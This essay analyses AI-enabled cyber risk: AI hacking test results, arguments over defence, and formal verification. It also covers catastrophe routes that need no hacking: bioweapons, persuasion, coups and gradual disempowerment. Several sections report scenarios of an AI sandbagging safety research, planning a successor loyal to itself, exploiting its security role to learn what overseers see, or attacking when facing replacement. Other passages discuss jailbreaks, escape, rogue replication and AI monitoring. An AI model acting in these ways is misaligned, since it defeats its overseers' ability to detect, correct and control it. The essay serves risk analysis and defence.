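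More recent cyberattacks have had physical but local effects. Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over the previous six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure. It also reported that attackers had shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days in the same period. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

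### The sceptics' case

John Halstead of the research organisation GovAI made a base-rate argument in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. He said NotPetya was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. States and criminals have had decades to cause more damage, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain what AI will change.

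Halstead also doubted that AI could break into the most important infrastructure, which involves many different tasks in unfamiliar systems. He thought an AI that could manage this would be very close to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the same article, Bruce Schneier said he wasn't worried and that when people told an AI to break into a network, the results were "not great". He expected defenders to gain more in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws before releasing software, though he called the interim "kind of scary".

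*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, April 2026) gives a reason to expect the record to continue. Attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and Maschmeyer thinks today's AI is much better at detection. AI lets attackers work faster and more cheaply, but it doesn't necessarily make any particular attack more likely to succeed. He points to a Chinese state group that used Claude against about 30 targets in 2025. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the group got into only a few of the targets. If the group had needed to break into one particular power company, it would probably have failed.

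On this theory, AI helps small criminals most and states attacking large, well-defended organisations least. But Maschmeyer's prediction depends on defenders patching the flaws they find, and the backlogs of 2026 show that many don't.

Saxe's view is the most recent of the four and the least settled. He thinks cyberwar has so far disappointed attackers, largely because physical systems can often be operated manually. But he gives substantial probability to large numbers of AI agents finally producing strategic effects.

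### How the 2026 tests change that case

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

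Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a range that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI learned little from the failure about its industrial skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

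| AISI range | Target | Best result in 2026 | Important things it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | 6 of 10 attempts (May) | Active defenders, defensive tools, any penalty for setting off alerts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts (May) | Active defenders; the model also started with access |
| Zero Energy | Hardened research company | 12 of 12 attempts (December) | Security staff or AI responding to the attack, cloud services, real users |

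Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run count for Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had to devise new techniques, which weakens Maschmeyer's claim that AI struggles with original attacks.

The result has some large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test didn't prove that AI could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks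 on their own.

AI can now break into a network when told to, at least in a laboratory. Schneier's and Halstead's doubts about this ability therefore look outdated. So does a June 2026 benchmark, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which concluded that the AI systems of the time were far from reliable as end-to-end attackers. Maschmeyer's doubt about stealth remains more credible, because AISI hasn't yet shown a model hiding from people who are looking for it.

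The evidence on industrial systems is weaker than the evidence on company networks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on such systems, and three produced workable plans about 90% of the time. The best open-weight model did so 36% of the time. But the models only wrote plans, using information that Frenos supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos and Booz Allen sell security services, and Frenos didn't name the models it tested. None of these tests shows that a model could keep a real utility out of service for weeks.

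### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

Base rates are useful only if future attackers resemble past ones. AI could make them different by removing the shortage of skilled people. Stuxnet needed some of the best hackers in the world, but one person may soon be able to direct many AI agents. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that a coding agent can now write and run the necessary programs on request. In one case, a model also exploited a break-in that another model had started.

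The skill AI provides helps only attackers who were held back by a lack of skill. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes an expert who thinks state hackers can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and mainly lack intelligence about their targets. AI may therefore help smaller states and armed groups more than it helps the strongest states. Saxe made a similar point, adding that a group with no cyber programme might now get a very good one.

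AI could also let attackers hit many places at once. Saxe imagined Russia repeating its Ukrainian blackout in a hundred places during an invasion. That would leave about 20 million people without power for four hours, or 80 million person-hours, which is about a two-hundredth of van der Merwe's week-long blackout. Adding sites isn't enough for a catastrophe unless the power also stays off much longer. It might, because repair crews couldn't drive to hundreds of substations in one evening.

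The best reply to the base-rate argument is that the record may be mild partly because capable attackers chose to hold back. States avoid attacking one another's power stations partly because they fear retaliation, and the Golden Gate Institute describes a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. A group with the same abilities but no fear of retaliation might show less restraint.

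Such groups may not have to wait long. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) found in August that the ability to break into weakly defended networks autonomously was no longer limited to a few closed models. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. But few groups want mass destruction for its own sake, and those that do still have to turn network access into physical damage. In one case, an intruder using mostly Claude explored the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identified a water-management system, but Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the intruder reached the system's controls.

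### Military AI agents that nobody can remove

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues in more detail that AI cyberattacks could be catastrophic. MAICAs are AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations without human help. Dubber and Lazar argue that states would aim them at electricity, fuel and water because threatening to cut off these services is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Such an agent would be a cheap substitute for nuclear deterrence, and competition to have one could lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

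Dubber and Lazar consider the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, from researching a target to acting on the access gained. In 2025 they thought AI tools could already handle each stage separately except the last, where the agent decides for itself how to achieve its goal. They thought the remaining work was mainly to join the tools together and improve that last stage. Single models have since carried out long chains of steps in AISI's ranges, so this part of their forecast looks accurate.

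Dubber and Lazar see the greatest danger in rogue replication, in which an agent keeps parts of itself on machines in many countries and replaces any that defenders remove. Software has no equivalent of the fuel shortage or broken engine that eventually stops a rogue tank. They concede that running a large model across scattered machines would be slow and unreliable, but expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

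Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile. Computer networks follow strict rules, so an agent has less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya were simple programs of a few hundred kilobytes, yet together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would prevent the danger, because states can easily hide these weapons and can't reveal an exploit for inspection without making it useless.

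Their argument is stronger on persistence than on damage. They use a definition of catastrophe that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the lower end, and $14 billion in losses is very different from a disaster like that. In their worked example, an agent wipes an electoral commission's servers eight days before a vote, just before the commission would have printed its voter lists. This could seriously harm a democracy, but the example doesn't explain how an agent would keep the power off once staff began operating the grid by hand.

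A persistent agent could still make a blackout much worse. Ukraine's operators needed manual control for only a short time. If an agent kept returning to the control network, staff might have to run the grid by hand for months, and few utilities have enough trained people for that. Hardened software would help by leaving the agent fewer machines to return from.

### Could a cyberattack start a war?

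The 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety post lists calmer relations between great powers as a benefit of cyberdefense. A nuclear war would do far more harm than any blackout, so even a small reduction in its probability could be the most valuable result of better security. But nobody has a good estimate of that reduction, and people make most of the decisions that could turn an intrusion into a war.

Saxe imagined a government spending between $100 million and $1 billion to train open-weight models for a surprise cyberattack. His interviewer pointed out that even a weapon that didn't work could help start a war, by giving a leader who already wanted one another reason to think they could win. Hardened software would prevent this only if the leader knew about it and believed it would stop the attack, and the officials promoting the weapon would have an incentive to say it wouldn't.

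War could also begin with a misunderstanding. A country might find an intruder in a network that carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders. The intruder may only be spying, but the country can't easily tell, because spies and saboteurs both start by gaining hidden access. If its leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate, they may feel pressure to act while they still can. Better security would make such intrusions rarer, but leaders would still have to interpret the ones that succeeded.

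False information could cause a similar crisis without hacking. In November 1979 US warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down. Secure software might stop an intruder from planting false data, but independent sensors and people willing to check them protect against both hackers and accidents.

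Dubber and Lazar say less about nuclear weapons than about power grids, partly because researchers already understand the nuclear danger well. Public statements by nuclear-armed states indicate that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, and physical controls and human overrides can limit the damage from a faulty system. These protections are mostly political and organisational.

General hardening might make this route slightly more dangerous in one respect. Maschmeyer expects better defences to make cyber conflict between states less intense overall, but warns that as attacks become harder, some states may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which increases the risk of unintended escalation. Defending warning and command systems specifically is easier to justify, because leaders who trust those systems have less reason to act early.

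Software flaws therefore mainly affect whether an intruder gets in. What happens next depends on whether leaders identify the intruder correctly, believe their own weapons still work and can talk to the other side. Two governments already close to war could also find many other reasons to start one, so blocking a cyberattack may remove only a small part of the risk.

### How large each disaster could be

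The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If the 100 million people in van der Merwe's blackout produced nothing for a week, the lost output would be about $170 billion. Deaths and damaged equipment would add to this, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. The lost output from a hundred Ukrainian-style blackouts, calculated the same way, would be about $0.8 billion.

| Scenario | Approximate size | Threshold reached |
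|---|---|---|
| Attack on one water utility or power plant | Days of disruption | Usually below a critical incident |
| A hundred Ukrainian-style blackouts at once | 20 million people for four hours | Close to a critical incident |
| Another NotPetya | $10 billion | Critical incident |
| Week-long blackout for 100 million people | About $170 billion in lost output, plus deaths | Far above a critical incident, probably below $1 trillion |
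| Blackout lasting months after widespread damage to equipment | Many deaths, and possibly over $1 trillion | Catastrophic, but probably not existential |
| War between nuclear powers | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths | Catastrophic and possibly existential |

Even if one large country lost power for several months, most of the world could still send it food, engineers and equipment. An attack on infrastructure would have to spread across many countries, or lead to a war, before it seriously threatened humanity's long-term prospects.

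### Hardened software or spare transformers?

Hardening works best against malware like NotPetya, which spreads through ordinary computers at thousands of companies. Staff can't switch to manual operation when a customer database is erased, so preventing infection and keeping backups that the malware can't reach matter more. General defence also helps most against this kind of attack, because companies around the world use the same few operating systems.

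Blackouts and water failures are different because engineers have other ways to limit them. They can segment the network, dividing it into parts with strict controls on what passes between them, so that an intruder in the billing system can't easily reach the pumps. Segmentation slowed the models in Booz Allen's tests but often didn't stop them. It works better when someone is monitoring the network, and 16 minutes gives human staff very little time to respond. AI that monitors the control network and cuts off intruders automatically might respond fast enough, but a false alarm could interrupt the water supply.

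Manual operation helps after every other defence has failed, whether the attacker is a teenager, a state or a rogue AI. Dubber and Lazar recommend local controls that people can use when the network is down, and paper or other offline copies of critical records. They say many operators lack these fallbacks because they cost too much or because the operators trust their outer defences. The fallbacks also require staff who remember how to use them. Saxe's interviewer doubted that modern armies have any equivalent for their communications. If they don't, hardened software is more important there.

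If an attack burns out a transformer, manual control won't help and operators will need a spare. Spare equipment is also useful after a storm or a bombing, but large spares are expensive, and a country would need many of them to recover from attacks on dozens of sites. Simple mechanical protections may be cheaper. For example, hackers can't hold a mechanical pressure relief valve shut, because it isn't controlled over a network.

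Sabin reports that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a test or a failed attack might interrupt a service. Given that risk, limited money and the slow patching of old equipment, a mass search for bugs is a poor first step for many utilities. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. A small waterworks could follow most of that advice this year, and check in an afternoon that its staff can still run the pumps by hand.

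## Can defences hold against attackers far more capable than humans?

The attackers considered so far have been people, or AI systems about as good at hacking as skilled people. A superintelligence might take only minutes to find a flaw that human experts had missed for decades. Software secure enough to halve ordinary cybercrime might not slow a superintelligence down, because the superintelligence would need only one flaw that everyone else had overlooked.

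### One remaining flaw

Suppose a system has n flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds each with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker misses any particular flaw with probability 1 − p, and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

**chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

The table applies this to a weak attacker and a strong one, using invented rates of 1% and 50% for finding each flaw.

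| Flaws left | Weak attacker (p = 1%) | Strong attacker (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 97% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the first 50 flaws cuts the weak attacker's chance of getting in by more than a third but makes almost no difference to the strong attacker, who gets in half the time even after 99 fixes. Hardening a system against a very capable attacker therefore achieves little until it is nearly complete. A large bug-fixing programme could prevent a lot of crime without much changing the risk from very capable attackers. A small system is worth a great deal of effort if defenders can fix every flaw in it.

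Several layers of defence help if breaking one doesn't make the next easier to break. Four layers with one flaw each cut the strong attacker's chance of getting through from 50% to about 6%, but with five flaws in each layer the chance is still 88%. Layering therefore adds useful protection once nearly all the flaws have been fixed, but does little to make up for leaving many unfixed.

### Can defenders find every flaw first?

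Optimists reply that a finished program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually fix them all. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that once defenders patch a flaw, attackers can never use it again. The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that an ideal defender's system would have no flaws for even an ideal attacker to use, but it expects many dramatic AI-enabled incidents unless security practice changes substantially.

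Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that cybersecurity will end up strongly favouring defence. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin expects that if good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers will run it on every code change and find all the bugs before release. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AI copies couldn't write code free of such bugs, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

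Simple arithmetic supports Buterin when both sides have equally good models. Suppose a model finds each flaw 90% of the time and a program starts with 100 flaws. One search leaves about ten. If every search is independent, an attacker with the same model will almost certainly find at least one of those ten, but the defender can search again. After three searches the attacker's chance falls to about 9%, and after four to about 1%. If the model instead misses the same flaws every time, searching again doesn't help the defender, but an attacker with that model misses them too.

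A defender with a better model can still lose if the attacker's model finds different flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a defender that finds and blocks a million flaws and attack techniques, and a weaker attacker that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If both draw at random from the same pool, and the defender's million make up 99.9% of it, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding one. But if the better model finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker's chance is zero.

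Evidence from Firefox suggests that searching a program with one model doesn't make it safe from a stronger one. Mozilla tested Mythos Preview as an outside tester and fixed about twelve times as many vulnerabilities in one version of the browser as Claude Opus 4.6 had found earlier. The searches probably differed in effort as well as model. Still, defenders would have to search old software again with each new model before attackers get one as good. *The dual use gap* asks who guarantees that defensive AI will find every path first and defend everyone.

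New code also brings new flaws. The Schneier on Security essay says that software people generate quickly with AI is generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and many of their users don't understand security. Buterin accepts that developers of less important software will probably keep using productivity gains to add features rather than remove bugs, but he expects better of systems that keep people alive. However, his evidence for a falling bug rate is a trend line from a chatbot's survey, and the default passwords in industrial equipment show that essential systems aren't always well secured.

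### What a proof can rule out

Searching for flaws reduces their number, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. In the formula, n is then zero for that class, so the attacker's skill no longer matters. Lohn argues that even a superintelligent AI couldn't directly break software that has been formally proved secure. It would have to attack the proof's assumptions instead, which leaves defenders with less to do.

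Some other limits apply to any attacker, however intelligent. An intruder can't copy data out faster than the connection carries it. Guessing a random 128-bit key would take about five million years on average, even at a trillion trillion guesses a second. But Lohn notes that most encryption in use rests on experts' belief, not a proof, that it is hard to break. A superintelligence might find a mathematical shortcut that avoids guessing.

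According to Bankless, Buterin was arguing by May 2026 that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. AI has since helped prove limited properties of many small libraries, so this part of his case looks stronger than it did in 2025. Attackers still have several ways in that these proofs don't rule out.

One weakness of formal proofs is that the specification can be wrong. A program might be proven to show salary records only to managers, but if the specification counts every contractor as a manager, contractors can see the records too and the proof still holds. Buterin concedes that such flaws will persist because human intentions are complicated. AI could help by looking for odd consequences of a specification, but someone still has to decide which are acceptable.

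Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change data in the next, so a program that has been proved correct may still behave incorrectly. Lohn warns that hardware flaws can be hard to patch, and that a software workaround may slow the machine. Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that others can verify it. That could help with new machines, but owners would have to replace the old ones.

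Side channels reveal secrets through physical effects such as power use. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin* gives the example of a perfectly proven encryption scheme that leaks its private key through electrical fluctuations. Proofs also don't stop an attacker from tricking someone into giving up a password.

The hardest flaws to plan for are of a kind nobody has thought of. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes over a calculation can reveal a secret key. Before then, few engineers would have thought to mention timing in a specification. A superintelligence might discover several more such effects, and nobody can estimate how many there are. Disconnecting a machine from networks still gives some protection against them.

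Some researchers hope to go beyond verifying software and prove that AI systems will be safe in the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, so we are nowhere near proving that a molecule is harmless. The speaker supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

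These objections do little to weaken a proof that an image decoder won't crash, because exact rules define what the decoder does, but they weaken the claim that verified software would make a superintelligence safe much more. A superintelligence could also act through people, laboratories and machines that no proof covers.

### Would defenders have an AI they could trust?

Buterin's argument depends on defenders having AI nearly as capable as the attacker's. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a friendly AI with enough time could block any particular plan, but he fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the better AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI.

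In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, since both a takeover and large physical defences could take years. His argument is more convincing for factories and air filters than for software, because an attacker can send a new exploit around the world in seconds, while many defenders take weeks to install a patch.

In the same discussion, Abram Demski also objected that the best AIs in *AI 2027* are all allied against humanity, so the people building defences would be relying on their enemies. The AIs could produce poor versions of any defence that might stop them. Davidson suggested asking human experts for ideas separately and treating an AI's failure to mention a good one as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant.

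Formal proofs partly address Demski's concern, because developers can check them with a separate program that the suspect AI didn't write. They can't easily check an AI's claim to have found no more bugs. Thane Ruthenis argued in the discussion that a superintelligence might offer humans tools that exploit errors in the proof checker or in human thinking. People can reduce the risk from errors in the checker by examining it very carefully, since it can be much smaller than the software it checks. The risk from errors in human thinking remains, especially if the AI also writes the specification.

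Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead of destructive AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He hadn't read Buterin's essay and wasn't discussing software security. Optimists now have a better example from software, where Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, although the defenders still fell behind on repairs.

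### Which advantages survive when both sides use AI?

Lohn collected nine advantages that researchers have claimed for attackers and nine for defenders, then considered how AI might change each. He found no single answer to which side AI helps more and called his assessments preliminary. The table summarises eight of the 18.

| Advantage | Who has it | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | Defender | Could grow, as small organisations gain expert help |
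| Seeing the whole network | Defender | Could grow, though attackers may fool AI monitors |
| Plenty of computing power on site | Defender | Survives, because intruders have to use small models or send data out |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Defender | Shrinks if AI speeds up the slow steps |
| Backups and manual controls | Defender | Shrinks if AI replaces staff and their controls |
| Needing only one success | Attacker | Survives, and grows if AI allows more attempts |
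| Less bureaucracy | Attacker | Survives, because defenders still need approvals |
| Many targets share the same weakness | Attacker | Grows if a few AI models write similar code, but could shrink if they vary it |

The defender's computing power may matter more against a superintelligence than against ordinary hackers. A model that needs a data centre can't run on a pump controller, so it has to send commands to the controller from outside, and defenders can watch or cut that connection. They have no such advantage while an attacker studies open-source code on its own machines.

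Using AI for defence gives attackers another target. Lohn warns that an attacker might trick a defensive agent into wiping computers or shutting down services. More capable models have historically been harder to secure against such tricks. An attacker with a copy of the defending model could practise on it billions of times before the real attack.

The advantage may also shift between attackers and defenders more than once as AI improves. Lohn suggests that AI that reliably carries out standard security work could first help defenders. AI as skilled as the best human hackers might then favour attackers, until superhuman AI lets defenders build systems that even superhuman attackers struggle to break. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, describes a similar possible recovery for defenders and adds that customers might eventually patch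 programs themselves, without waiting for the vendor. The essay calls these ideas speculation.

Even if the optimists are right about the long run, defenders have to get through the transition first. Golden Gate Institute argues that rapid change generally favours attackers until things settle down, because attackers can try a new tool immediately while defenders have to test it first. If AI keeps improving quickly, that may not happen before a superintelligence arrives.

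### What are delay and detection worth?

If defenders can't keep an attacker out, they may still catch it before it does serious harm. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes how AI could do this inside a laboratory. An AI would read every command an employee enters, block the most suspicious ones and alert someone else. For some jobs, employees would tell an AI administrator in English what they needed done, so they would never hold the permissions a thief needs. AI could also write and maintain strict access rules that people find too tedious to manage.

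The post is mainly about insiders, including outsiders who impersonate them, and assumes that the monitoring AI is trustworthy. It suggests that a trusted model could monitor an untrusted one in much the same way. Redwood Research thinks these measures could drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but is very unsure how they would affect computer security overall.

Detection matters most when catching one attempt ends the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success and a 30% chance that defenders notice and stop the attacker for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, while without detection it could keep trying until it got in. These figures are invented, and a superintelligence might be much harder to notice.

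This approach works best while an AI is inside the laboratory and its developer can switch it off. If defenders catch an AI that has escaped, it may lose only a few machines and one zero-day. The Golden Gate Institute notes that human attackers hesitate to use zero-days because they may become useless once detected. A superintelligence with hundreds of them would have less reason to hesitate.

Monitoring can still slow an attacker that knows how to avoid it. Lohn points to mathematical limits on how aggressively an intruder can act without becoming detectable. Defenders can also add delays, such as requiring a person to approve large transfers or mass deletions. A week's delay could save a laboratory if its staff use it to disconnect the servers, but it would help far less against an escaped superintelligence that nobody knows how to stop.

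Imperfect defences might also deter an AI from attacking. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position. Suppose such an AI expects a 70% chance of getting what it wants by waiting, and would lose everything if it attacked and failed. It would attack if it expected a 99% chance of success, but not if better security cut that to 60%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have less to lose, and might attack even with a 10% chance of success.

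## Which AI catastrophes need no hacking at all?

AI could lead to catastrophe in at least five ways without anyone breaking into a computer. People could use AI to make biological weapons, or leaders who lawfully control powerful AI could use it to seize power. An AI system could persuade people to give it power, or misuse access that its developer gave it. Institutions could also hand decisions over to AI until people had little influence left. Perfectly secure software would leave most of this risk in place, because it would still do whatever an authorised person or AI told it to do.

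### Biological weapons

Someone could make a biological weapon with AI help without hacking anything, if they had a model that would answer dangerous questions, materials, a laboratory and enough skill to make and release the agent. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects most large AI-enabled terrorist incidents to involve open-weight models or poorly safeguarded closed ones. A user can get past a closed model's safeguards with a carefully worded prompt. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing costs a few thousand dollars at most, and often someone else has already done it. Casper says a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 such models.

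There is little evidence that this help is enough to cause mass deaths. Casper mentions an attack in India whose planners consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin, but he knows of no major biological or chemical incident. The significant help that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report is more worrying, though that help was below the company's danger threshold. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so an attack with it could become a critical incident without threatening humanity. An existential catastrophe would probably require a very contagious engineered disease, which is much harder to make.

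An attacker could use hacking to get a more capable model, or one with its filters switched off. But once open-weight models can give attackers enough help, almost all of this risk would remain even if software were perfectly secure.

The most useful defences here are physical. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The figures are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures. Cyberdefense has a supporting role, since Buterin's plan fails if an attacker can hack the sensors and other protections to switch them off.

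### Persuasion

Persuasion becomes dangerous when an AI uses it to get something else, such as money, a helper in a laboratory or control of weapons.

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* suggests that an AI might not need to be extraordinarily persuasive to win officials over. It deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. Its fictional AI, Agent-5, uses ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can and makes sure they see evidence that it is trustworthy. According to the scenario, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many of the officials already believed it was safe and were more worried about China. A story can't show that this would happen, but people who want to use a powerful tool plausibly won't need much persuading.

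An AI could influence everyone who chose to consult it, so most of the risk from AI persuasion would remain even if all software were secure. Hacking would add to that risk, because stolen emails could show which arguments would work on a particular official or supply material for blackmail.

Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices, serve their interests and can point out manipulation. He would accept starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. These assistants would need very secure software, because anyone who could tamper with one would control the advice its owner trusts most.

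### An AI that misuses its own access

An AI system may not need to hack anything if its developer already trusts it with important work. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-4, mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and the model ends up with goals the company didn't intend. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it as AI researchers. Agent-4 does most of this work well, but it deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might expose it. It also plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

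None of this exploits a software flaw. The paper says an AI in this position might escape from its data centre, but doesn't consider that the most likely course, because somebody might notice an escape, whereas an AI that seems trustworthy will keep getting more responsibility anyway. The paper acknowledges that this could be wrong, partly because escaped copies could act faster without waiting for human approval.

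AI-enabled cyberdefense could even make this route easier. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, because the model is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic, search for vulnerabilities and patch them. That job gives an AI detailed information about what its overseers can and can't see. A real laboratory that uses AI to prevent theft will have to decide which model to trust with such access.

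A sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It points out that the high-profile incidents all involved models in training or in tests designed to push their limits. This is reassuring about the chatbots that customers use, but less so about models that developers use internally, often before release and with fewer restrictions. The known incidents of 2026 were mostly break-ins, but break-ins have victims who can report them, whereas a model's deliberate sabotage of a safety experiment could be mistaken for an honest failure.

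Perfectly secure software would keep an AI within its permissions, so it couldn't erase records it wasn't allowed to change. Most of the danger would remain, because an AI with permission to write training code can do a lot of harm without exceeding that permission.

### Coups by people who control the AI

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them with systems that obey one person. It describes four ways to seize power with fully autonomous military AI:

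- A head of state or general gets the military to adopt systems that obey them personally.
- Someone, most likely an AI company's leader, makes the systems secretly loyal to them.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes over the military's systems.
- Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI secretly builds a private force of drones or robots.

Only the third needs hacking, but it could account for more than a quarter of the risk. If one company's AI designs most of a country's military systems, those systems may share flaws, and a few exploits could then capture or disable much of the army. Forethought recommends using powerful AI to harden AI projects, governments and essential infrastructure before anyone widely deploys equally powerful hacking tools. Of the work discussed in this section, this targeted defence has the clearest case for reducing catastrophic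 risk.

Secure software would also make it harder for a spy or junior employee to plant a secret loyalty. It would do much less to stop a chief executive who can order staff or AI workers to plant one. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against senior executives too. If the robots are built to obey a president, the president doesn't need to hack them. Perfect security might even help that president keep power, since opponents couldn't hack the robots either.

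AI could also help with more familiar ways of taking power, such as winning elections through targeted propaganda and then dismantling the courts. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so seizing power does not require hacking.

Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than today's, and most also require armies to deploy it widely. A seizure of power in these scenarios could be an existential harm even if few people died. Forethought thinks that whoever seized the leading AI country might be able to dominate the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely.

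### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their civilisation without any person or AI plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to workers.

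If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all the work people do now, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Workers would have less money to spend, so businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government that got most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. AI companies could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

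In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or government payments but have little say in how the economy develops. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could eventually lead to extinction.

This process requires no hacking, because companies and governments would choose each step themselves, and most steps would be legal. Better security might speed it up slightly by making AI systems safer to rely on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. On this account, cyberdefense has a small role because the critical event could be a cyberattack, but a society that fragile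 could also collapse after a financial crisis or a failed harvest.

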